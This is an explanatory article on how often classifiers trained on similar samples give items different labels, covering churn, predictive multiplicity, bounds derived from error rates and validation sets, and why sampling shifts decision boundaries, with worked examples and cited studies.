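# Disagreement between classifiers trained on similar samples, on validation data and on whole populations

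## What it means for two classifiers to agree

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each item to a class, such as spam or not spam. Developers retrain classifiers often, and the new version usually scores about the same as the old one, but the two can still classify some items differently. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) repeatedly trained a classifier that predicts whether a drug-like molecule is biologically active. Each training used a fresh bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the original sample and equal to it in size, to imitate a new draw of data. Between two trainings, accuracy changed by 1.8 percentage points on average, a difference of about four correct answers on the 242 test molecules, while 16.1% of the molecules, about 39, changed class.

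### Basic terms

Suppose a hospital holds 100,000 doctors' letters and wants to find those that report a bad reaction to a drug. Staff read 1,000 letters and label each one. Of these, 800 form the training sample, the labelled items from which an algorithm learns the classifier. The other 200 form the validation set: labelled items that stay out of training and serve to score the result. The population, or full dataset, is everything to which the hospital will apply the finished classifier, here all 100,000 letters. (Many studies divide the held-out items again, into a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final score. For comparing two finished classifiers the distinction seldom matters, and "validation set" can stand for both.)

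Most classifiers compute a number between 0 and 1 for each item, often read as a probability, and assign a class by comparing that number with a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a letter at 0.51 counts as reporting a reaction and a letter at 0.49 does not. The threshold can be based on how serious the two kinds of mistake are. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets it to the weight given to a false alarm divided by the sum of the weights given to a false alarm and a miss. If missing a reaction is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. When the threshold is 0.5, a retraining that moves a letter from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its label, but a much larger move from 0.6 to 0.95 does not.

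Suppose 40 of the 200 validation letters actually report a reaction, a prevalence of 20%, and the classifier flags 50 letters, 30 of them correctly.

- Accuracy is the share of all items with the right label. The classifier gets 30 positive and 140 negative letters right, so accuracy is 170/200, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive: 30/50, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags: 30/40, or 75%.
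- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%.

### The same score and the same labels

Agreement between two classifiers on validation data can mean that they have the same score or that they give each item the same label. Ten letters are enough to show the difference. Letters 1 to 5 report a reaction (+) and letters 6 to 10 do not (−).

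| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Classifier A | − | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Classifier B | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

A mislabels letters 1 and 6, and B mislabels letters 2 and 7, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Each also flags five letters, four of them correctly, which gives both a precision, recall and F1 of 80%. These scores can't distinguish the two classifiers, yet they label letters 1, 2, 6 and 7 differently. Their disagreement rate, the share of items that two classifiers label differently, is 40%.

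With only two classes, exactly one classifier is right whenever the two disagree. If each is right in half of these cases, their scores are equal. Had B erred on letters 1 and 6, as A did, the scores would be the same as before, but the disagreement rate would be zero. The disagreement rate depends on whether the mistakes fall on the same items, which can't be determined from the scores because they only count mistakes.

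In *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper from Google, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues give the range of possible disagreement for a realistic pair of classifiers, one with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. At best, the successor keeps every correct answer and corrects a further 1% of items, so the two disagree on 1%. At worst, they share no mistakes and disagree on 19%, the sum of their error rates. Actual disagreement can be well above the minimum. In *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021) compared top-performing classifiers trained on the same data whose performance differed by less than 5%. They disagreed on between 10.64% and 28.81% of validation items, depending on the dataset.

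The two kinds of agreement also require different data to check. Measuring accuracy requires true labels, which the hospital has for 1,000 letters. Comparing the labels that the two classifiers assign doesn't, so the hospital could run both on all 100,000 letters and count the differences exactly. Cormier and colleagues describe a similar practice among developers of large products, who run the old and new versions on as many as a billion unlabelled items and pay people to label only the items on which the versions differ. But agreement doesn't prove that the classifiers are correct, because both can make the same mistakes.

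Classifiers can disagree often on some items and never on others. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on resampled versions of COMPAS, a set of records of American defendants, to predict who would reoffend. All 100 gave the same prediction for one person in the test set, but they split on another, so that person's prediction depended on which classifier was used. A disagreement rate of 20% could mean that predictions for 60% of items never change between classifiers and those for the other 40% are coin flips.

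### What can differ between two training runs

Suppose a second team at the hospital repeats the project from the start. Its classifier could come out differently for several reasons.

The two samples differ in which items they contain. The second team draws another 800 letters from the same archive, and its sample lacks some unusual letters that shaped the first classifier but includes other unusual ones.

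Samples can differ in how many letters of each kind they contain. At a prevalence of 20%, a random sample of 800 letters contains 160 positive ones on average, but anything from about 138 to 182 would not be unusual. The mix of positive letters also varies, for example in how many are about rashes and how many are about heart problems. A team may also set the proportions deliberately, for example by collecting extra positive letters because they are rare.

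**Their labels.** Two readers can disagree about whether a vague letter reports a reaction, so even identical letters can carry different labels.

The **random seed** is a number that fixes the parts of training otherwise left to chance, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

**The modelling choices** include the type of model, the features it uses, its settings and the decision threshold. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts such choices by how much the developer knows about their effect. The categories are intentional, conventional (made because everybody makes them) and arbitrary (like the seed), and most real choices are a mixture.

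Disagreement between classifiers trained on similar samples comes from differences in which items were in each sample and how many of each kind. Much of the published evidence comes from studies that keep one training sample and vary something else, usually the seed or the modelling choices. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes the data seed, which decides which items go into the training, validation and test sets, from the model seed, which controls chance during training. A study that "varied the seed" may therefore have changed the training sample, or only the starting weights.

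Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) made the best-known attempt to rank these sources, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They took five tasks, among them image recognition and sentence classification, and varied one source at a time, with 200 random seeds for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variance in scores. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of examples. But scores can stay the same while labels change, as the ten letters show. Resampling also changed the items used for scoring as well as those used for training, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that the limited size of the test set accounted for most of the effect. The ranking is a good reason to take sampling seriously, but it does not establish that a new training sample changes more labels than a new seed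 does.

In practice, the sample and the starting weights often change together, because a team that collects its own sample will normally not copy another team's starting weights. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes both changes in its definition of disagreement, which concerns two models trained on independent samples with no coordination between the training processes.

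### Names for the phenomenon

Several research communities came upon the problem separately and named it after whatever they were varying.

| Name | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | The version of a product: its examples, features or both | The task |
| Cross-sample churn | The training sample | The source of the data and the training method |
| Rashomon effect, predictive multiplicity | The model, among all those with nearly the lowest error | The dataset and the family of models |
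| Underspecification | Usually the random seed | The training sample, the method and, nearly, the validation score |
| Instability, in clinical statistics | The training sample | The steps for building the model |
| Replicability | The training sample | The algorithm and the random seed |

Churn is an industrial term. Cormier and colleagues considered successive versions of a working product, where changed answers can confuse users and disrupt other software even if average performance improves. In one of their experiments, the earlier version had 4,000 training examples and 84 features, and the later version had 5,000 and 89, so churn measured this way combines the effects of new data and new features. Other researchers have since applied the word to networks retrained on identical data. Prastalo and Jablonka added "cross-sample" for cases where the sample changes.

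Leo Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error on a given dataset is below a chosen limit, typically the lowest achievable error plus a small allowance. Breiman explained that when many models are nearly tied, a slight change in the data is enough to make the training procedure choose a different one. For example, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree (a classifier built as a sequence of yes-or-no questions) with almost the same test error. Breiman was comparing the structure of the trees, though, and two trees made of different questions can still give most items the same labels.

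Predictive multiplicity is the narrower case in which the nearly tied models give conflicting labels. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, illustrate it with 100 points at the corners of a square, 25 at each, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. A classifier that divides the square with a straight line can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers reach this maximum accuracy of 75%. Each misclassifies a different corner, so any two of them disagree on 50 points. The tie comes from the problem itself, not from sampling or a random seed. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that contradicted it on more than 17% of people. They found it by searching for the model that disagreed most, so the figure describes a worst case. Ordinary retraining may not produce that model,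 and such figures are not comparable to average churn rates.

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors with equivalent scores on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how such predictors behave after deployment under distribution shift, when the data a classifier is used on differ from the data it was trained on. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, the paper reports that predictors differing only in their random seed could score alike on held-out data but behave differently on tests designed to resemble difficult conditions of use. If distribution shift alone caused the failures, these predictors should have failed in the same way.

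Clinical statisticians call this kind of disagreement instability, and they usually compare a patient's estimated risk before any threshold turns it into a class. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish stability of the average risk in a population, of the whole distribution of risks, of the risks in subgroups and of the risk for one individual. The average can be stable even when the estimate for the patient being treated is unstable. Riley and Collins borrow the statistician Frank Harrell's phrase "example model" for any single trained model, since another sample of the same size would have produced a different one. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* calls the collection of models that could have been produced a multiverse.

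Theoretical computer scientists set the strictest standard. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) defines an algorithm as reproducible, now called replicable, if with high probability it returns exactly the same output on two samples from the same source. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) makes explicit that the two runs must share their internal randomness, so only the data changes between them, whereas a seed study changes only the seed. Few algorithms in ordinary use would meet this standard, because two classifiers that differ on even one item in a million don't count as the same output.

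Evidence gathered under one of these names may still bear on another. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) asked whether items on which similarly performing models conflict are also those whose predicted labels change when the training data is updated. The conflicted items often included most of those that changed. This is some evidence that studies with a fixed dataset can identify the items whose labels are likely to change. The number of conflicted items is a weaker guide to how many labels will change, because an item counts as conflicted if any two models in the set differ on it, whereas an update involves only two models, the old one and the new one.

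## What a validation score can and cannot say about the full dataset

The range of 1–19% that Cormier and colleagues gave for classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy is one case of a general formula. Suppose there are two classes, and classifiers A and B have error rates e₁ and e₂ on the same items. If b is the share of items that both get wrong, A alone is wrong on e₁ − b of the items and B alone on e₂ − b. The classifiers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

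disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

The validation scores determine e₁ and e₂ but not b.

### The limits on disagreement

The share b can't be larger than the smaller error rate, so the disagreement rate is at least |e₁ − e₂|, the gap between the error rates. It is highest when b is zero, and the classifiers then disagree on e₁ + e₂ of the items. (If e₁ and e₂ add up to more than 1, some mistakes have to coincide, and the maximum is 2 − e₁ − e₂.)

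For two classifiers that are both 90% accurate, the possibilities look like this:

| Mistakes the classifiers share | Both wrong | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10% | 0% |
| Half of them | 5% | 10% |
| As many as chance would produce | 1% | 18% |
| None | 0% | 20% |

On the hospital's 100,000 letters, the same pair of scores is compatible with no conflicting labels at all or with 20,000.

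The 18% applies if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by A on a letter makes a mistake by B neither more nor less likely. Both are then wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of letters. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the equivalent formula for agreement, the product of the accuracies plus the product of the error rates, which here gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

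That 18% is also a ceiling on the average disagreement between independently retrained classifiers. Madani, Pennock and Flake show this in *Co-Validation* by considering one item at a time. If a share eₓ of all possible retrainings misclassify item x, two independent retrainings disagree on it with probability 2eₓ(1 − eₓ), since either one can be wrong while the other is right. For a given average error e, the average of this probability over all items is largest when every item is equally difficult. It is then 2e(1 − e), or 18% for an error of 10%, although a single pair of classifiers can reach 20%. If instead half of the retrainings misclassify each letter in a difficult fifth of the archive and none misclassify the rest, the average error is still 10%, but average disagreement drops to 10%.

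### Where real classifiers fall between the limits

Classifiers tend to share more mistakes than they would by chance. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Geirhos and colleagues found that neural networks with different architectures agreed more than pairs of people did on which images they got wrong.

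The table compares these limits with measured disagreement for five of the nine chemistry datasets that Prastalo and Jablonka used. The lowest possible disagreement is the average gap in accuracy between two retrainings, and the highest is twice the average error rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Lowest possible | Highest possible | If errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI (liver injury from drugs) | 72.4% | 4.1% | 55.2% | 40.0% | 16.8% |
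| MOF-thermal (heat stability of porous materials) | 71.8% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| CYP2D6 (drugs processed by a liver enzyme) | 75.2% | 4.2% | 49.6% | 37.3% | 13.3% |
| BACE (activity against an enzyme) | 77.9% | 1.8% | 44.2% | 34.4% | 16.1% |
| BBB-Martins (drugs that enter the brain) | 86.7% | 1.7% | 26.6% | 23.1% | 8.0% |

Measured disagreement was far from both limits and well below what independent errors would produce. Accuracy predicted the disagreement rate poorly. The classifiers for DILI and MOF-thermal were almost equally accurate, but their disagreement rates differed by five percentage points. The BACE classifiers were more accurate than the CYP2D6 ones, yet disagreed more often.

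*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model for the cases between full overlap and independence. In this model, B copies A's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the items and behaves independently on the rest. If both have error rate e, the disagreement rate is (1 − c) × 2e(1 − e), and c equals Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance. The BACE figures correspond to copying on about 53% of the molecules.

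A rule of thumb that disagreement roughly equals the error rate of one classifier would also narrow the range. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of neural networks on image benchmarks and found this pattern repeatedly. The error rate was typically 90–100% of the disagreement rate when the two networks had separate training samples, and 100–130% when they had the same sample and only the random seed differed.

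Jiang and colleagues prove that the error rate and the disagreement rate of retrained classifiers are equal on average if the classifiers are well calibrated as a group. For example, take all the letters that 70% of retrained classifiers would flag, and suppose that 70% of those letters are positive. A classifier picked at random misses 30% of the positive letters and wrongly flags 70% of the negative ones, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Two classifiers picked at random disagree when one flags a letter and the other doesn't, which also happens 42% of the time.

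But the rule depends on calibration, and Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when the rule would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels. On Prastalo and Jablonka's nine datasets, disagreement was only 52–77% of the error rate, so the rule would have overestimated disagreement from the scores.

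### Measuring disagreement on a random sample

The problem is much easier for someone who has the labels that both classifiers assigned, and not only their scores. *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* (Kääriäinen and Langford, 2005) treats the disagreement between two trained classifiers as the fixed probability that they label a randomly drawn item differently. If the validation set is a random sample from the population and neither classifier depends on it, the number of disagreements in it follows a binomial distribution. The validation disagreement rate can then be too high or too low by chance, but on average it equals the population rate.

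If the hospital's two classifiers disagree on 20 of 200 randomly drawn validation letters, the best estimate is that they disagree on 10% of the archive, or 10,000 of its 100,000 letters. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 6–15%.

The disagreement between two classifiers also limits their error rates. Kääriäinen and Langford use the fact that a classifier's error rate can't exceed another classifier's error rate plus the disagreement between them. If A has an error rate of 10% on the archive and B differs from A on 3% of the letters, B's error rate is between 7% and 13%, and the hospital can work this out without labelling another letter. The hospital can also use disagreement to test whether validation scores hold elsewhere. If both classifiers had a 3% error rate on validation data and the same rate on the archive, they could disagree on at most 6% of the archive. Disagreement on 11%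 would prove that at least one of them has a higher error rate on the archive than on the validation data.

### When only the score is available

Developers often publish an accuracy or an F1 score without the individual predictions behind it, so readers know only the limits on disagreement. A larger validation set doesn't help, because even a million labelled letters would determine e₁ and e₂ almost exactly but leave b unknown.

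A confidence interval around the score doesn't show how often two classifiers would disagree either. Yousef (2019) explains in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers* that an interval based on the test sample alone describes how the score of one fixed classifier would vary with new test items. It leaves out the variation from drawing a new training sample, so the performance of a retrained classifier can fall well outside it. This variation can be large for the classifiers Yousef discusses, which combine many biological measurements and often learn from only a few hundred patients. Yousef recommends an interval that covers both sources of variation, but that interval would still describe only the score, so two classifiers with scores near its middle could label many patients differently.

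The limits are looser with more than two classifiers. Renard and colleagues define discrepancy for a whole pool, where an item counts if any one classifier differs from the others. At least one classifier must be wrong on such an item, so the share of these items can be as high as the sum of all the error rates. Five classifiers that are each 90% accurate could therefore disagree on up to half of the items.

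### When the validation set is small

Suppose two classifiers give the same label to every item in a random validation set of 300. If their true disagreement rate is p, the probability of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. In a population of a million, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 items with conflicting labels.

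Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of items and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They derived it for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a simpler approximation, ln(1/α)/n, with nearly the same result.

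| Items checked, with no disagreement | Highest rate still plausible | Conflicting labels in a million items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

The usual practice of reporting an average plus or minus a standard deviation does not work when there are no disagreements, because the standard deviation is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Kääriäinen and Langford complain about published accuracies of "1.00 ± 0.0" for this reason.

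Small samples are even less informative about rare classes. If 1% of the population is positive, 300 random items contain three positives on average. If the classifiers agree on all three, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 63% on their disagreement rate among positives, so the validation set would provide almost no information about the items the hospital is looking for.

Comparisons between pairs of classifiers need even more data. Klein and colleagues simulated the chance-corrected measure of agreement, on which 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. With 400 items, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed published comparisons of vision models with people, many reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

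All these calculations assume independent draws. Ten letters about the same patient provide less information than ten about different patients, so the limits are too optimistic for a validation set in which many patients appear more than once.

### When the validation set has a different mix of items

Teams often add positives to a validation set on purpose, because 1,000 random items at 1% prevalence would contain only about ten. This can change both the disagreement rate and the positive overlap (the items that both classifiers flag, divided by those that at least one flags). A constructed example shows how much. Classifiers A and B both have 90% recall, and both wrongly flag 1% of negatives. Their labels combine as follows:

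| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Negatives | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 98.4% |

The team validates the classifiers on 500 positives and 500 negatives, then applies them to a million items, 1% of which are positive. In each sum below, the positives come before the negatives.

| | Validation set | Population |
|---|---|---|
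| Flagged by both | 425 + 2 = 427 | 8,500 + 3,960 = 12,460 |
| Flagged by only one | 50 + 6 = 56 | 1,000 + 11,880 = 12,880 |
| Flagged by neither | 25 + 492 = 517 | 500 + 974,160 = 974,660 |
| Agreement | 944/1,000 = 94.4% | 987,120/1,000,000 = 98.7% |
| Positive overlap | 427/483 = 88% | 12,460/25,340 = 49% |

Agreement is higher in the full population than on the validation data, and positive overlap is lower, even though neither classifier has changed. Agreement rises because the classifiers disagree on 10% of positives but only 1.2% of negatives, and the population is almost entirely negatives. Positive overlap falls because there are 99 negatives for every positive, so the small fraction of negatives that each classifier wrongly flags makes up more than half of its list. A and B agree on a much smaller share of these negatives than of the positives they flag. Each flags 18,900 items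 in the population, and switching from A to B would replace 6,440 of them.

The change in the disagreement rate follows from a general formula. Divide the population into groups that don't overlap and that together include every item. If group g makes up a share w_g of the population and the classifiers disagree on a share d_g of that group, then

population disagreement = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

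If two classifiers disagree on 10% of positives and 1.2% of negatives, they disagree on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.2% = 5.6% of a validation set that is half positives, and on 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1.2% = 1.288% of a population that is 1% positives.

Positive overlap is a ratio, so calculating it requires two such sums, one for the items that both classifiers flag and one for the items that at least one flags. In the example, overlap is 89% among positives and 25% among negatives. The overall figure moves towards 25% as positives become rarer, and would be 29% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

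Overlap in the population would have been even more uncertain from the scores alone. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the overlap could be 100% if the classifiers flag the same items, or as low as 27% if they share as few as possible.

The calculation assumes that the rates within each class are the same in the validation set as in the population. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain when such an assumption is reasonable when using a classifier to estimate prevalence. Sometimes the class shapes an item's features, as when a buyer decides whether to recommend a product and then writes a review accordingly. A change in the share of buyers who recommend it needn't change what reviews from either group look like. Because a classifier uses only the features, its outputs within each class then stay the same, and so do the joint outputs of two classifiers. In other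 cases the features determine the class, as when readers judge a review helpful because it is long and polite. A change in the mix of reviews can then alter the rates within each class, and a correction for prevalence alone will be wrong.

Having too many easy cases in the validation set causes the same kind of error, even if prevalence is the same as in the full dataset. Suppose 90% of the hospital's letters are clear and 10% are vague, and the classifiers disagree on 1% of the clear letters and 30% of the vague ones. Disagreement across the archive is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. If the staff leave out the vague letters because they are hard to label, disagreement on the validation set will be only 1%.

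Selection can also make the labelled items harder than the dataset as a whole. Madani and colleagues studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the items for people to label, usually those it is least certain about. On tasks such as sorting newsgroup posts by topic, an error estimate from the chosen items alone was too high. They got a better estimate on every dataset they tried by training two classifiers on halves of the labelled data and counting their disagreements on ordinary unlabelled items.

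A team that knows how it selected the validation items can correct for the selection by measuring the disagreement rate in each group and weighting it by the group's share of the population. Wu and Resnick recommend uneven sampling in some cases because it can make better use of a limited number of labels. But the correction may be imprecise. In the example, 92% of the disagreements in the population are among negatives, and the team estimates the rate for negatives from six disagreements in 500 items. A 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.4–2.6%, or about 4,000 to 26,000 negatives with conflicting labels.

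### When the same items also served to choose the classifiers

The binomial calculation requires that neither classifier depends on the validation items. Teams often break this condition by trying many settings and keeping the version that scores best on the validation set. That version is likely to be good, but also to have been lucky on those items. If both teams at the hospital choose their classifiers on the same 200 letters, both classifiers will tend to be right more often on those letters than elsewhere, and so will agree more often there. In the extreme case, both label all 200 letters correctly and therefore never disagree on them, however often they disagree in the archive.

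Choosing a pair of classifiers for its agreement on validation data affects the score more directly. Suppose a team compares 100 unrelated pairs on 200 items, and every pair has a true disagreement rate of 10%. The lowest observed rate will typically be about 5%. If the team keeps that pair and reports 5%, the reported rate is half the pair's rate in the full population.

Mania and colleagues discuss how far such reuse can distort measured accuracy. If k classifiers are fixed in advance, their scores on n test items deviate from the true values by on the order of √(log k / n). If each new classifier can depend on earlier scores, the distortion can grow to about √(k/n). With 100 classifiers and 10,000 items, these come to 2 and 10 percentage points, leaving out constant factors. But researchers have reused ImageNet's validation images for years, and replications with new images found little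 or no distortion of this kind. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity of the classifiers. If two classifiers make nearly the same mistakes, chance raises or lowers their scores by nearly the same amount, so trying the second adds little opportunity to select a classifier whose score is too high by chance. This is reassuring about accuracy on a large benchmark, but it doesn't establish that disagreement measured on a few hundred reused items is unbiased. Measuring disagreement on a fresh random sample avoids the problem and requires no true labels.

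### Why a larger deployed dataset doesn't reduce disagreement

Conflicts between two classifiers' labels do not average out over a large dataset. Averaging reduces random errors in repeated measurements of one quantity, but here each letter gets one label from A and one from B. If the labels conflict, classifying another million letters does not resolve the conflict. Once training is over, the two decision rules are normally fixed, so running them again on the same letter gives the same two labels.

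In the group-share formula, the number of items in the population doesn't appear. Only the group shares and the disagreement rates within groups matter. If a dataset grows and its mix stays the same, the number of conflicting labels grows in proportion. What does shrink is the uncertainty in the measured rate, as the classifiers with a true disagreement rate of 1.288% illustrate:

| Items classified | Expected conflicting labels | Range of measured rates in 95% of samples |
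|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.6–2.0% |
| 100,000 | 1,288 | 1.22–1.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 12,880 | 1.27–1.31% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,288,000 | 1.286–1.290% |

The disagreement rate may be higher or lower in a larger dataset with a different mix of letters. If the hospital adds an archive with many vague letters, the rate goes up. Adding labelled letters to the training set is different because it would change the classifiers' decision rules. Madani and colleagues observed that disagreement generally fell as training sets grew.

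Totals can hide these disagreements, because opposite ones cancel out. In the million-item example, A and B each flag 18,900 items, so a hospital that only wanted to count flagged letters would get the same number from either. But if it wanted to contact the patients, about a third of the names on its list would depend on which classifier it had used.

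## Why different training samples give different decision rules

A learning algorithm sets the boundary between two classes using only its training sample, so training on a different sample moves the boundary. The items whose predicted class changes are mostly those whose class was hard to predict anyway. Changing these predictions has little effect on accuracy, so two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many items.

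### An illustration with one feature

Suppose that each item has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that its chance of being positive equals x. (The example is invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.) Of the items at x = 0.7, 70% are positive. The classifier is a cut-off t, and it labels everything above t positive and everything below t negative. It is right with probability x above the cut-off and 1 − x below it. Adding this up over all items gives

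accuracy = 0.75 − (t − 0.5)².

The best cut-off is therefore 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 75%. No rule can do better, because an item near the middle is almost equally likely to belong to either class.

A team has to estimate the best cut-off. If it fits a straight line to the labels of about 420 items and puts the cut-off where the line crosses 0.5, the learned cut-off has a standard deviation of about 0.02. A second team with its own 420 items gets a slightly different cut-off, and the two classifiers disagree on exactly the items between the two cut-offs. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average distance between two cut-offs is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. With σ = 0.02, the classifiers disagree on 2.3% of items on average.

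The (t − 0.5)² term in the accuracy formula averages σ², or 0.0004, so expected accuracy is only 0.04 percentage points below the best possible 75%. In a population of 100,000 items, two classifiers would disagree on about 2,260, but each would make only about 40 more mistakes than the best rule.

Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.52 relabels 2% of the items. An item at x = 0.51 is positive with probability 51%, so calling it negative lowers the chance of being right by two percentage points, which is also the average for items between 0.50 and 0.52. The total loss of accuracy is 2% × 2% = 0.04%. Moving the cut-off twice as far doubles both the number of relabelled items and the average loss on each, so disagreement grows in proportion to the error in the cut-off, while the loss of accuracy grows with the square of that error.

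| Training items | Standard deviation of the cut-off | Average disagreement | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.5% | 0.16 |
| 420 | 0.02 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 1,700 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.01 |

Comparing validation scores would almost never show that the two classifiers differ. When each is trained on 420 items, their accuracies differ by about 0.05 percentage points on average, and distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take more than 300,000 labelled validation items. About 130 unlabelled items are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one that the classifiers label differently.

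The classifiers disagree mostly near the cut-off. Two retrained classifiers give conflicting labels half the time for an item at x = 0.50, 43% of the time at 0.51 and about 1% of the time at 0.55. At 0.60 they practically never disagree.

### Boundaries in real problems

Part of the error in a learned boundary comes from chance in the labels, even if the items stay the same. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) isolate this part in *Observational Multiplicity*. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying a loan is recorded in the training data as either having repaid or not. If events had gone differently, the same borrowers would have had other labels, and training on those would have been just as legitimate. In a small example, George and colleagues drew labels three times for the same points and trained a linear classifier on each draw. The three classifiers disagreed on four of the points.

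Predictions should vary most for items whose true probability is close to one half, and less for items with many similar neighbours, because chance differences in the neighbours' outcomes partly cancel out. This is hard to test directly, since a loan, for example, can't be repeated to see whether it would turn out differently. One substitute is to train a model, draw new labels from its predicted probabilities and train again. The result depends on the first model being roughly right. If that model predicted only probabilities of 0 and 1, it would generate the same labels every time, and the method would show no variation.

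With several features, the boundary is a line or surface that can tilt as well as shift. Sun, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Stability Enhanced Large-Margin Classifier Selection*, call the boundary's movement between training samples "decision boundary instability". They observed that the classifier with the lowest estimated error sometimes had an unstable boundary.

The squared relationship in the illustration is a case of a more general result in *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties* (Sun, Qiao and Cheng, 2014). It applies to classifiers that estimate the probability of a positive and compare it with one half. Let r be the typical error of the estimated probability. The result also depends on how many items are hard to classify: the share whose true probability is within ε of one half is at most proportional to ε^α, for some number α. Then, in the worst case,

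- disagreement shrinks in proportion to r^α;
- error above the best achievable level shrinks in proportion to r^(1+α).

In the illustration α is 1, because doubling the width of a band around the cut-off doubles the number of items in it. Disagreement then shrinks at rate r and excess error at rate r². A larger α means fewer hard items and less disagreement, but excess error still shrinks faster by a factor of r.

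More data reduces r slowly when there are many features. If α is 1 and the true probability varies smoothly, disagreement falls as n^(−2/(d+4)), where n is the number of training items and d the number of features. Halving it takes 8 times as much data with two features and 128 times as much with ten. These rates are for methods that assume only smoothness. A method that correctly assumes more, such as the straight line in the illustration, can reduce disagreement much faster.

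The trade-off is easiest to see in the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an item the majority label of the k most similar training items. Disagreement between classifiers trained on two samples is proportional to 1/√k, and the part of the excess error that comes from sampling is proportional to 1/k. A larger k therefore makes the classifier more stable, but too large a k includes neighbours that no longer resemble the item.

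Sun and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated data with two features, where the lowest possible error rate was 21.5%. With 500 training items, two weighted versions of the method had measured error rates of 21.5% and 21.6%. Classifiers trained on separate samples disagreed on about 8% of items, close to the predicted rate. The measured error rates, which come from 1,000 test items, are somewhat low. The theoretical formula puts the error rate about 1.6 points above the minimum, which is still only about a fifth of the disagreement rate.

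### What averaging two models reveals about their disagreement

Eaton and colleagues relate disagreement to accuracy without assuming anything about how hard the items are. They consider models that output a number, and define disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and true values. If a third model predicts the average of the first two, then

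D = 2 × (MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 × MSE of the average).

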